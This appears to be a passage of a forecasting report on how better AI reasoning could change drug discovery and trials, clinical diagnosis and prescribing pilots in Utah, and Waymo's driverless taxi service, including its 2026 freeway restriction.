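| September 2026 | First patient in phase 3 (planned) |
| November 2028 | Last patient joins (planned) |
| December 2029 | First results (planned) |
| March 2030 | Application to the regulator (planned) |
| September 2030 | Approval, if all goes well |

Finding the candidate took 18 of about 129 months, or 14%. If Insilico had found it instantly, the drug might have reached patients in March 2029 instead of September 2030. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, told reporters that AI speeds up the work leading up to a candidate, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic."

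If the drug works, that will be good evidence that AI can find useful targets but little evidence about general reasoning, because Insilico used software it built for drug discovery and chose the target almost seven years before GPT-6 Astra.

### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs has more money and arguably better models, but it has not announced any drug in human trials. It started in 2021 as an offshoot of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold program predicts the shapes of proteins. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced that its new design engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test. The test measures how well a model predicts the way a protein and a potential drug molecule fit together when the pair is unlike those in its training data.

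Demis Hassabis, who runs Isomorphic Labs, said in 2025 that its drugs would be in clinical trials by the end of that year. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reported in January that he now expected the first trials by the end of 2026. In May he said he "misspoke" and had meant preclinical work, according to Quartz (2026).

On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding. It reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology, and Hassabis said the money would help move the first programmes "towards clinical trials". Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, notes that this round and the company's $2.1 billion round in May were the two largest biotech investments this year.

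Isomorphic's delay happened before the trials, in the part of the process that AI is supposed to speed up. A company designing several drugs at once may reasonably spend longer on its first candidates, so the delay doesn't mean the molecules are bad. But funding and benchmark accuracy can mislead forecasters. Either measure would have put Isomorphic well ahead of Insilico, although Insilico is preparing for phase 3 results.

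### Success rates, phase by phase

A single drug can succeed or fail by luck, so success rates across many drugs are better evidence. The figures still quoted most often come from a 2024 Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. According to ProMarket's summary, 80 to 90% of them passed phase 1, compared with a historical norm of about half, but only about 40% passed phase 2, which was no better than usual.

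Newer data supports this pattern. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares small biotech companies that use AI with similar ones that don't.

| | 2024 analysis | IQVIA, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 80–90% | 75% |
| Phase 2 | About 40%, the same as the norm | On a par with similar companies |
| Phase 3 | No record yet | Too few to analyse |

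The drop from 80–90% to 75% probably means little, since the two analyses cover different, small sets of drugs. Roland points out that if companies were using AI to push weak drugs through phase 1, more of those drugs would fail in phase 2, and that hasn't happened. The gain in phase 1 therefore looks real, although companies that use AI may differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Industry-wide success rates have not changed from the year before.

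AI could help in phase 1 and not in phase 2 because the two phases mostly test different things. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, including whether the body absorbs it, how long it lasts and whether it is toxic. Chemists can design for these properties using data from thousands of earlier drugs. Phase 2 mostly tests whether acting on the target helps people with the disease. According to Roland, the largest group of AI programmes design a molecule for a target that biologists already knew, and a smaller group use AI to find the target. So in most cases, AI has not yet been used to improve the choice of target, which is what phase 2 mostly tests. Rentosertib is one of the exceptions, so its phase 3 trial is more informative than most.

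### Better candidates or faster ones?

Suppose AI did learn to choose targets well enough to raise the phase 2 success rate from 29% to 45%. With the other rates from the table unchanged, the number of approvals from 1,000 drugs that enter human trials would be

$$1000\times0.52\times0.29\times0.58\times0.91\approx80$$

before the improvement and

$$1000\times0.52\times0.45\times0.58\times0.91\approx124$$

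after it. That is 55% more approved drugs from the same number of candidates. Roland counts 79 new medicines that reached patients somewhere in the world in 2025, so a similar gain would mean more than 120 a year.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the starting rate. If 40% of drugs already pass phase 2, the norm ProMarket quotes, raising the rate to 45% would increase the number that pass by only 12.5%. Estimates of the starting rate differ partly because researchers count different drugs and years. A forecaster should therefore define the pass rate first, then use that definition to compare AI-discovered drugs with others.

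Faster discovery brings each drug forward by about three years, a one-off gain. After that, the number of new drugs per year depends on how many candidates enter trials and how many of them succeed. AI could supply ten times as many candidates, but drug companies would need far more money, clinics and volunteers to test them. If trial capacity stays the same, the extra candidates would wait in a queue, and AI could increase the number of new drugs only by supplying candidates that are more likely to succeed.

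Better candidates would also create a new obstacle by sending more drugs into phase 3 trials, which are usually the largest and most expensive. In this example, the number of drugs that reach phase 3 rises from 151 to 234, so companies would have to run 55% more of these trials to get the full benefit. They might manage this by starting fewer weak projects, since each approved drug would need about 8 candidates in trials instead of about 13.

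Better target selection is also harder to verify than faster chemistry. A company knows within months whether AI has made its chemists faster, but it has to wait for phase 2 results to find out whether AI picks better targets. Those results arrive about six years after a drug enters its first trial.

### Making the trials shorter

A trial can't be shorter than the treatment it tests, but much of the remaining time is spent waiting for other things, such as recruitment. In the phase 2a trial of rentosertib, each patient took the drug for 12 weeks, but the trial ran for 16 months, according to the dates in *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*. In phase 3, Insilico expects to spend 26 months recruiting people for a one-year treatment.

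#### Recruitment

IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* called recruitment the largest opportunity to shorten trials. Insilico, for example, expects to need about 50 hospitals and clinics to recruit 320 patients for its rentosertib trial over 26 months, or about one patient per site every four months. If it could fill the trial in six months, the drug would arrive 20 months sooner, which is more time than Insilico could have saved by finding the molecule instantly.

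General-purpose AI models could help recruit patients for drug trials by searching medical records for people who meet the entry conditions. But hospitals have to allow the search, and patients have to agree to take part, knowing that they may get a placebo. For a rare disease, there may be too few suitable people near a trial site.

An AGI-level advance could also shorten the gaps between trials. For rentosertib, the gap between the end of phase 2a and the start of phase 3 is two years. Across the industry, these gaps grew by three months in the IQVIA Institute's latest figures. Companies use the time to analyse results, plan the next trial, talk to regulators and raise money. Better reasoning could speed up the analysis and planning, but probably not the fundraising.

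#### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is something doctors can measure early that stands in for what patients care about. Osteoporosis drugs are meant to prevent fractures, but most people in a trial won't break a bone in any given year. According to an essay from Asimov Press, phase 3 trials of these drugs therefore typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. If a regulator accepts bone density as evidence instead, a company can run a much smaller and shorter trial, because nearly every patient's bone density changes measurably.

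A drug can improve a surrogate measurement without helping the patient, so regulators want proof, from earlier trials that recorded both, that improving the measurement also helps patients. AI may be good at finding new surrogates in old data, but it can't validate one for a disease that has no successful treatment to study yet. A good surrogate lowers what Catalini and colleagues call the verification cost, because researchers can identify a bad drug sooner. Finding good surrogates may well be the most valuable thing better reasoning could do for drug development, since each one would shorten trials for every later drug against the same disease.

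#### What regulators have changed

Several regulators have tried to shorten the process directly. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced vouchers for selected drugs, aiming to review them in one or two months instead of 10 to 12. Trials would take as long as before, but a drug with a voucher would reach the market up to 11 months sooner, about a third of the time that tenfold faster discovery would save.

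Roland reports that the FDA has published draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their drug applications, and that Japan's regulator has created the post of Chief AI Technology Officer. These steps may prevent confusion over AI-generated evidence, but they do not reduce the number of patients a company has to recruit or the time it has to follow them.

### Exposure, limiting factor and deployment stage

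The three measures come out differently before and after a drug enters its first human trial.

| | Finding a candidate | Testing it in people |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | High for choosing targets and designing molecules, lower for laboratory work | High for planning, analysis and paperwork, low for treating and examining patients |
| Limiting factor | Data on how human biology works, and the speed of experiments | Recruitment and the time needed to see an effect |
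| Deployment stage | Paid routine service | Pilot |

Drug companies already pay for AI in drug discovery, and Roland notes that most of the AI research deals they signed in 2025 were for discovery. The resulting drugs are still at the pilot stage, because patients receive them only in trials. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) found that by October the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed.

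## Healthcare: diagnosing and treating patients

An advance in AI reasoning should change patient care much sooner than drug development. A new drug needs years of trials, but a doctor can start using a better model the day it goes on sale, if the rules allow it and somebody pays. However, a famous forecast of this kind about radiology has already failed, even though the technology improved a great deal.

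### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it was completely obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. According to The New Republic, he qualified this by saying, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

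The ten years have now passed, and radiologists are doing well. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that their average salary was $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota increased its radiology staff by 55% between 2016 and 2025, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that US radiology jobs will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

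Gans, who was there when Hinton made the forecast, separates the prediction about the task from the advice about training. He considers the prediction to be within Hinton's expertise, while the advice depends on many things that are not. The advice makes sense only if all of these assumptions hold:

1. Software reads scans at least as well as a radiologist.
2. Hospitals let it do so without a radiologist.
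3. Reading scans is most of what radiologists do.
4. The number of scans stays about the same.

Software now performs nearly as well as radiologists on some narrow tasks, such as finding tumours in mammograms. But hospitals still generally want a radiologist to sign the report, and radiologists also choose the right scan, carry out biopsies and discuss difficult cases with other doctors. Demand has also grown, and the experts CNN interviewed think the increase in jobs is probably due to doctors' growing use of scans and an ageing population. Hinton was too optimistic about the software, but his bigger mistake was to assume that software able to do one of a radiologist's tasks could replace the radiologist.

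Even a large gain in speed can leave the number of jobs unchanged. Suppose radiologists spend 60% of their time reading scans, and software cuts the reading time by a third. Each scan then takes 20% less of their time overall, so the same staff can handle $1/0.8=1.25$ times as many scans. If the number of scans grows by 2.3% a year, that growth will use up the extra capacity within ten years.

The effects of following Hinton's advice would also have been hard to reverse. American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have run out in about 2021. If hospitals had restarted training then, they would have produced no new radiologists before 2026.

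### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence about AI that reads scans comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally examine each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to screening with AI support. The software sent some examinations to one radiologist and others to two, and helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

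Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates of cancer between screenings.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
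| Share of women without cancer who got a correct all-clear | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in detection is statistically significant, but the 12% reduction in cancers diagnosed between screenings is not. The trial achieved its main aim, which was to show that AI support is not worse than two radiologists by more than a small margin fixed in advance. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites interim results showing a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload and 29% more cancers detected.

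The gain for patients is harder to judge. By a rough calculation from the published rates, screening detected about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, but only about 11 fewer cancers were diagnosed between screenings with AI. Most of the roughly 80 extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have made the women ill. A trial of screening accuracy doesn't measure deaths, so it can't show how much patients benefit.

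The trial is good evidence for AI as an assistant. If every examination normally gets two readings, a 44% cut means that roughly 88% got only one. AI therefore replaced the second reading in most cases, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show what would happen without a radiologist. The reduction also depends on the country, because in the United States, for example, one radiologist usually reads a mammogram and there is no second reading to replace. Where radiologists are scarce, hospitals will probably give them other work instead of employing fewer, and ecancer reports that the researchers see staff shortages as a particular reason to adopt the system.

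Checking the software took a long time because some of the cancers it missed could take up to two years to appear. The results came out in January 2026, almost five years after the first women joined the study. The software is a specialised program, not a general-purpose model.

### From exam scores to patients

General-purpose models do very well on medical tests. OpenAI reports that scores on HealthBench, its own test of health conversations, doubled between GPT-4o and o3, two models released about a year apart. It also acknowledges that clinics have been slow to adopt the models.

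A model's high score doesn't guarantee that its users will get good advice. In a randomised study that Bean and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in 2026, 1,298 people had to work out what might be wrong in a written medical scenario. Models that received the scenarios directly identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who didn't use them. People often left important details out of what they told the models.

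In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues from such results that patients should not yet use public chatbots for diagnosis. He points out that doctors spend years learning to diagnose from a confused and incomplete story. Bean's team tested models that are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. A forecaster would need a new test with real users to know whether they do, because the old models already scored almost perfectly on the written cases.

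#### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an AI tool during real patient visits. Penda's clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, see most patients without a doctor. The tool, AI Consult, checks their notes as they type and warns them of possible mistakes. In an early study of 39,849 visits that OpenAI ran with Penda, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to physicians who reviewed the records.

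A randomised trial then looked at the patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, compared 52 officers who had the tool with 51 who did not. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Patient died or went into hospital | 0.3% | 0.4% |
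| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Average spending on antibiotics | $3.71 | $3.85 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the two groups of officers did not see the same mix of patients at each clinic. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so AI may have had no effect on failures. The officers' notes and treatment plans improved with AI.

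These results don't contradict the earlier study. Most patients in primary care get better even if the officer makes a mistake, so fewer mistakes may make little difference after two weeks. Rare successes can also have little effect on the average. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2026), one of Penda's officers credits the tool with helping her catch a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Finding such a defect could matter a great deal to the child without changing the outcome at 14 days.

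Detecting small benefits also requires very large trials. Suppose AI lowers the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, which is about what the adjusted estimate implies. Researchers would need about 11,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and Penda had less than half as many. They would need more than 100,000 patients in all to detect a modest change in deaths and hospital stays.

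The biggest obstacle in this trial was that officers rarely followed the tool's advice fully, and a better model would not remove it. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, yet officers followed it fully in only 19.5%. A perfect model could improve the other 8% of the advice and might notice problems that GPT-4o, the model Penda used, missed. But clinics may gain more by finding out why officers don't fully follow good advice.

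Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time, since newer models probably reason better. GPT-4o was two years old when they published in 2026. If regulators demand a full patient trial of each new model, they will always approve outdated ones. They could instead approve a system and set tests that any replacement model must pass, but then they would have to trust that those tests predict patient outcomes.

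### How an AI earns permission to prescribe

Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, explains that US state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah can waive some of its own rules for a limited time so that a company can test an AI service. Under this programme, a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot on 5 October 2026 in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. The company has to earn its independence in steps:

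1. Nolla keeps the task narrow. It accepts adults with mild to moderate acne, who fill in a questionnaire and photograph their faces. The AI can choose only from a short list of approved creams and other skin treatments. Anyone who needs another kind of medicine goes to a clinician.

2. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it.

3. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues the prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews every case afterwards.

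4. From then on, physicians review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes these reviews as weekly. The company's plan, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes, is to review 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passes to a clinician.

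To move to the next step, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Physicians have to review every case for at least 12 weeks, so sampling can't begin before the end of December 2026.

These patient numbers are too small to rule out rare harms. If none of 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 such patients, it could still be as high as 0.6%, or about one in 170. That is probably enough evidence for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but a rate that high would be disastrous for a heart drug. This way of earning permission therefore works best for low-risk treatments, and success with acne is only weak evidence that AI can safely prescribe more dangerous drugs.

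#### The slower pilot

An earlier pilot in Utah suggests that permission can take much longer to earn than the plan implies. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has let patients use AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Physicians were to check the first 250 requests for each group of medicines before renewal and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months.

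One likely reason is a lack of patients. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites state data showing that Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The list includes drugs for blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and cholesterol. If each group needs 250 reviewed requests, 2,317 are enough for at most nine groups.

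The results also depend on how one counts agreement. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one of the two had agreed with 97% of all the renewal recommendations. Doctronic would fail Nolla's 95% standard on the first measure but pass on the second. For the test to be meaningful, a state should decide how to count agreement before it sees the results.

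The AI sent the other 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians judged 31% of these referrals overly cautious, or about nine unnecessary referrals per 100 requests. Doctronic can adjust the system to refer fewer patients, but the system may then approve more renewals that it shouldn't.

Permission also depends on people outside the agreement. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. Perrone reports that the board had learned of the pilot from the news. Officials refused the request in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still checking every renewal. They have since set up a working group with the board, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that board members helped develop the Nolla pilot.

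A state can't waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor who spoke to ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA approval. The FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). It could still decide to, so these pilots are a risky basis for a nationwide forecast.

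### Who is liable, who pays and what the AI can see

A doctor who acts on an AI's advice usually remains responsible for the decision, and so has a good reason to check everything. By contrast, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes Doctronic fully responsible for running and monitoring the service. Patients can still sue the company, which must also protect the state agencies involved against claims.

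This arrangement works only if errors are rare or cheap. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. If one renewal in 100,000 led to a $500,000 claim, claims would cost an average of $5 per renewal, more than the patient pays. The company could raise its price or buy insurance, but an insurer has few past cases on which to base a premium. Better reasoning makes errors rarer, but the company also needs enough cases to prove that they are rarer.

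Patients pay for both Utah services themselves, and Nolla's subscription costs $4.99 a month. This let the companies start without waiting for insurers, but few patients could pay for expensive care this way. Gizmodo's *Utah Becomes First State to Let AI Prescribe Medication* reported that Doctronic eventually wants insurance to cover its renewals or patients to pay an annual fee.

How a clinic is paid also affects whether it wants the technology. If an insurer pays a clinic $80 per visit, the clinic loses $80 whenever AI makes a visit unnecessary. A health service with a fixed budget keeps the money and frees the doctor's time. The same model could therefore spread quickly in one country and slowly in another. At Penda, running the model cost only $0.04 per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the tool. That is less than the clinics' patients saved on antibiotics, so the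 price of running a model is hardly an obstacle any more.

How much information the AI has about a patient depends on the record system. Penda built AI Consult into its own electronic records, so the tool could read an officer's notes without anyone copying them or asking a question. A hospital whose laboratory, pharmacy and wards use separate systems would have to connect them first. Even complete records only contain what someone has measured. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) notes that Doctronic's AI can't take the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but a pharmacist can.

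### Exposure, limiting factor and deployment stage

| Use | Exposure | Limiting factor | Deployment stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading screening mammograms | High | Proof that it is safe without a radiologist, which takes years to collect | Paid routine service in some places, with a radiologist |
| Advising clinicians | High | Clinicians' willingness to follow good advice, and access to records | Routine use at Penda |
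| Issuing simple prescriptions | High | Permission, liability and enough patients to prove safety | Pilot |
| Examining, nursing and operating on patients | Low | Staff, rooms and equipment | No comparable use of general-purpose models yet |

Better reasoning is most likely to change the work in the first three rows, but the obstacles there are mostly institutional. A state or an insurer can change its rules in a year, while drug trials take much longer.

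The Utah pilots matter more than their size suggests because they involve work that a person must take responsibility for. In the earlier example, the family doctor spends 10 of her 40 hours a week on such work. Suppose half of that is renewals and simple prescriptions. If AI issued them and she checked only one in ten, she would spend half an hour on them instead of five hours, which would free about 11% of her week. A model no better than today's might be enough, provided the state lets it issue the prescriptions.

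## Self-driving vehicles

Driverless taxis are much further along than the prescription pilots in Utah. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, sells rides in cars with nobody at the wheel in 15 American metro areas. It is an open question whether better reasoning would make such services spread faster. A general-purpose model alone can do very little of a taxi driver's work, so most of any effect would have to come through the driving system.

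### How a driverless car works

A driverless taxi repeats the same cycle several times a second:

1. Sensing. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, scan the surroundings. The software works out where the car is on a detailed map and identifies the vehicles, people, signs and cones nearby.
2. Prediction. The software estimates where each road user could go in the next few seconds, and how likely each path is.
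3. Planning. It compares possible paths for the car itself and picks one that is safe, legal and leads towards the destination.
4. Control. It turns the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration.

If the software can't choose a plan, the car can stop and request remote assistance. A person looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a path, and the car then drives itself.

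Ordinary traffic needs little general reasoning, because the software has learned from a huge number of similar scenes. Rare scenes are harder, as two Waymo recalls show. (A recall of a driverless car usually means a software update.) *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected a flooded lane on a fast road and slowed down but didn't stop. In both cases, the software detected the bus or the water but responded wrongly.

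### Driving models that reason

Some developers now build reasoning into driving software. The chip company Nvidia introduced Alpamayo in late 2025. It is a vision-language-action model, a type also used in robots, that takes in camera images and plans a path for the car. It also writes a short explanation of the path, for example that the car should move left because cones block the lane ahead. In Nvidia's tests, Alpamayo's planned paths were up to 12% more accurate in difficult cases than those of a similar model without reasoning, and it had at least a quarter fewer close encounters in simulation.

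In October 2024 Waymo published EMMA, a research model built on Google's Gemini. EMMA's planning improved by up to 6.7% when it first had to describe the important objects and choose a manoeuvre. In December 2025 Waymo said its driving system combined a fast part for immediate reactions with a slower part, trained using Gemini, for unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Waymo didn't say how many errors the slower part prevents.

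These gains are modest, and it is hard to tell how much they would improve safety. The accuracy scores mostly measure how close the planned path is to the one a human driver took, so a 12% gain doesn't mean 12% fewer incidents. Both research models are also far weaker reasoners than GPT-6 Astra, so their results are weak evidence of what a much better reasoner could do.

But a model that reasons much better may be too slow to drive. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers 29 metres a second. Alpamayo takes 99 milliseconds per cycle, in which time the car travels about 3 metres. If a model took ten seconds to answer, the car would travel 290 metres in that time unless it slowed down. General-purpose models may therefore help more away from the road, where they can search recordings for rare scenes, build simulations of them and write code. They might also take over some remote assistance, since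 a car that has safely stopped can wait a few seconds.

### Earlier promises

Self-driving cars have a long record of missed dates.

| Who and when | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would use driverless cars within five years | Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public in 2020, around Phoenix |
| Ford, 2016 | A car without a steering wheel in ride services by 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
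| Cruise, General Motors, 2017 | A large taxi service in 2019 | Cruise started in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding it in 2024 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars within two years of production, enough for a million rides a day | About 4,000 cars in October 2026 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | A small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

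People remember the boldest promises best, so this list exaggerates how badly the industry forecasts. The promises also failed for different reasons. Brin was off by about three years, but the technology did arrive. Waymo's 2018 promise was mostly about scale, and eight years later the company has a fifth of the cars it promised. Cruise had a working service but, according to the California State Assembly, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

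Even Waymo, the most successful company, has taken years to complete each step. Billington (2018), in *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California*, reported the permit in November 2018. Waymo began freeway rides seven years later, according to James (2025), in *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*.

### From 50,000 to 500,000 rides a week

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. The later figures in this table come from the forecasting site FutureSearch, and the growth rates are calculated from them.

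| Period | Paid rides a week | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to April 2025 | 50,000 to 250,000 | 16% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 250,000 to 500,000 | 6.5% |
| March to November 2026 | 500,000 to an estimated 550,000–700,000 | 1–4.5% |

Rides grew fivefold in the first eleven months and doubled in the next eleven. The last row is an estimate because Alphabet gave no weekly figure when it reported its results in July and October. On 17 November a spokesperson said only that Waymo handled over half a million trips a week, a level it had already passed by March.

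Waymo's target was a million rides a week by the end of 2026, which FutureSearch considers highly unlikely. Its median forecast for the next official figure, due in early 2027, is 650,000, and it gives a 90% chance that the figure will be below 880,000.

### What the California filings show

California requires detailed quarterly reports, which are better evidence than the round numbers in announcements. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the third quarter. Some of the second-quarter figures here are calculated from the changes it gives.

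| California, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | about 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | about 28 million | 33.3 million |
| Miles without a rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Remote assistance stops per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Remote assistance stops per 100 rides | about 3.3 | about 4 |
| Collisions per million miles | about 10 | 6.0 |

Rides fell 3% while miles rose 18%, and most of the extra miles were driven without passengers. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo was using cars to prepare for new areas, or that it was still recovering from a pause in freeway service. Waymo gave about 288,000 rides a week in July and August and about 357,000 a week in September, its best month so far in the state.

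The rate of human help rose per ride, because empty cars need help too, but did not change per mile. It is low in absolute terms. The 161,824 stops in the quarter average about 73 an hour across California. If each took a remote assistant five minutes, an average of six assistants would be busy at any moment. Waymo needs more staff than that to cover busy hours, and others to clean, charge and recover cars, but it clearly does not need one supervisor for each driver it replaces.

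The collision figure includes any contact, however minor, so it can't be compared with police statistics on human drivers. Waymo publishes its own comparisons with human drivers, and its latest estimate is 95% fewer serious crashes.

### The freeway restriction of November 2026

Waymo took its cars off freeways and recalled 3,871 vehicles after some drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one incident on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars near Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. A software update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow the car down when it might be in one.

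Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, but Hubbard dates the return to the end of July and says access came back gradually. The cars soon made the same mistake again. Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

Two of the autumn incidents drew particular attention. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car tried to pass police running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the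 Waymo to slow it down.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted the company's permit on 11 November. It found that the driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, so the regulator was also considering the failure of earlier fixes.

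The order became public on 17 November and applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on ordinary streets continued.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls that each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. The first was for closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on the repair. The second was for intersections where a person directs traffic, and Waymo had finished the update for it on 6 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and something then blocked its view of the officer.

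Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, so the restriction is compatible with a very good average safety record. The regulator acted on a specific danger to construction workers on foot, which an average over millions of miles can hide.

### Would better reasoning have prevented it?

The traffic break is the strongest case for the claim. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first one confused him, but he used common sense and stayed behind the police car. He argues that driving is partly social behaviour, so no set of traffic rules covers everything people do on the road. A general-purpose model that can work out the aim of an unfamiliar game could probably also work out what an officer weaving a patrol car across the freeway wants drivers to do. It would also have time to do so, because traffic behind a traffic break moves slowly.

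The construction zones are a more mixed case. According to NHTSA's summer report, the software may have failed to recognise the zone or put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard. Better reasoning might help with either problem, though the second could also come from badly chosen priorities. The Phoenix closures were planned, so an up-to-date list of them would have been enough to prevent the incidents there, without any reasoning. After the spring, Waymo improved how it identifies planned closures, but the autumn incidents suggest that this wasn't enough.

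Better reasoning also has to produce consistently better driving. Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the recall, and NHTSA has opened an inquiry because most of the violations it is examining happened after the update. Any learner driver can understand the rule, but a model that can explain it perfectly may still fail to apply it when a van hides half the bus.

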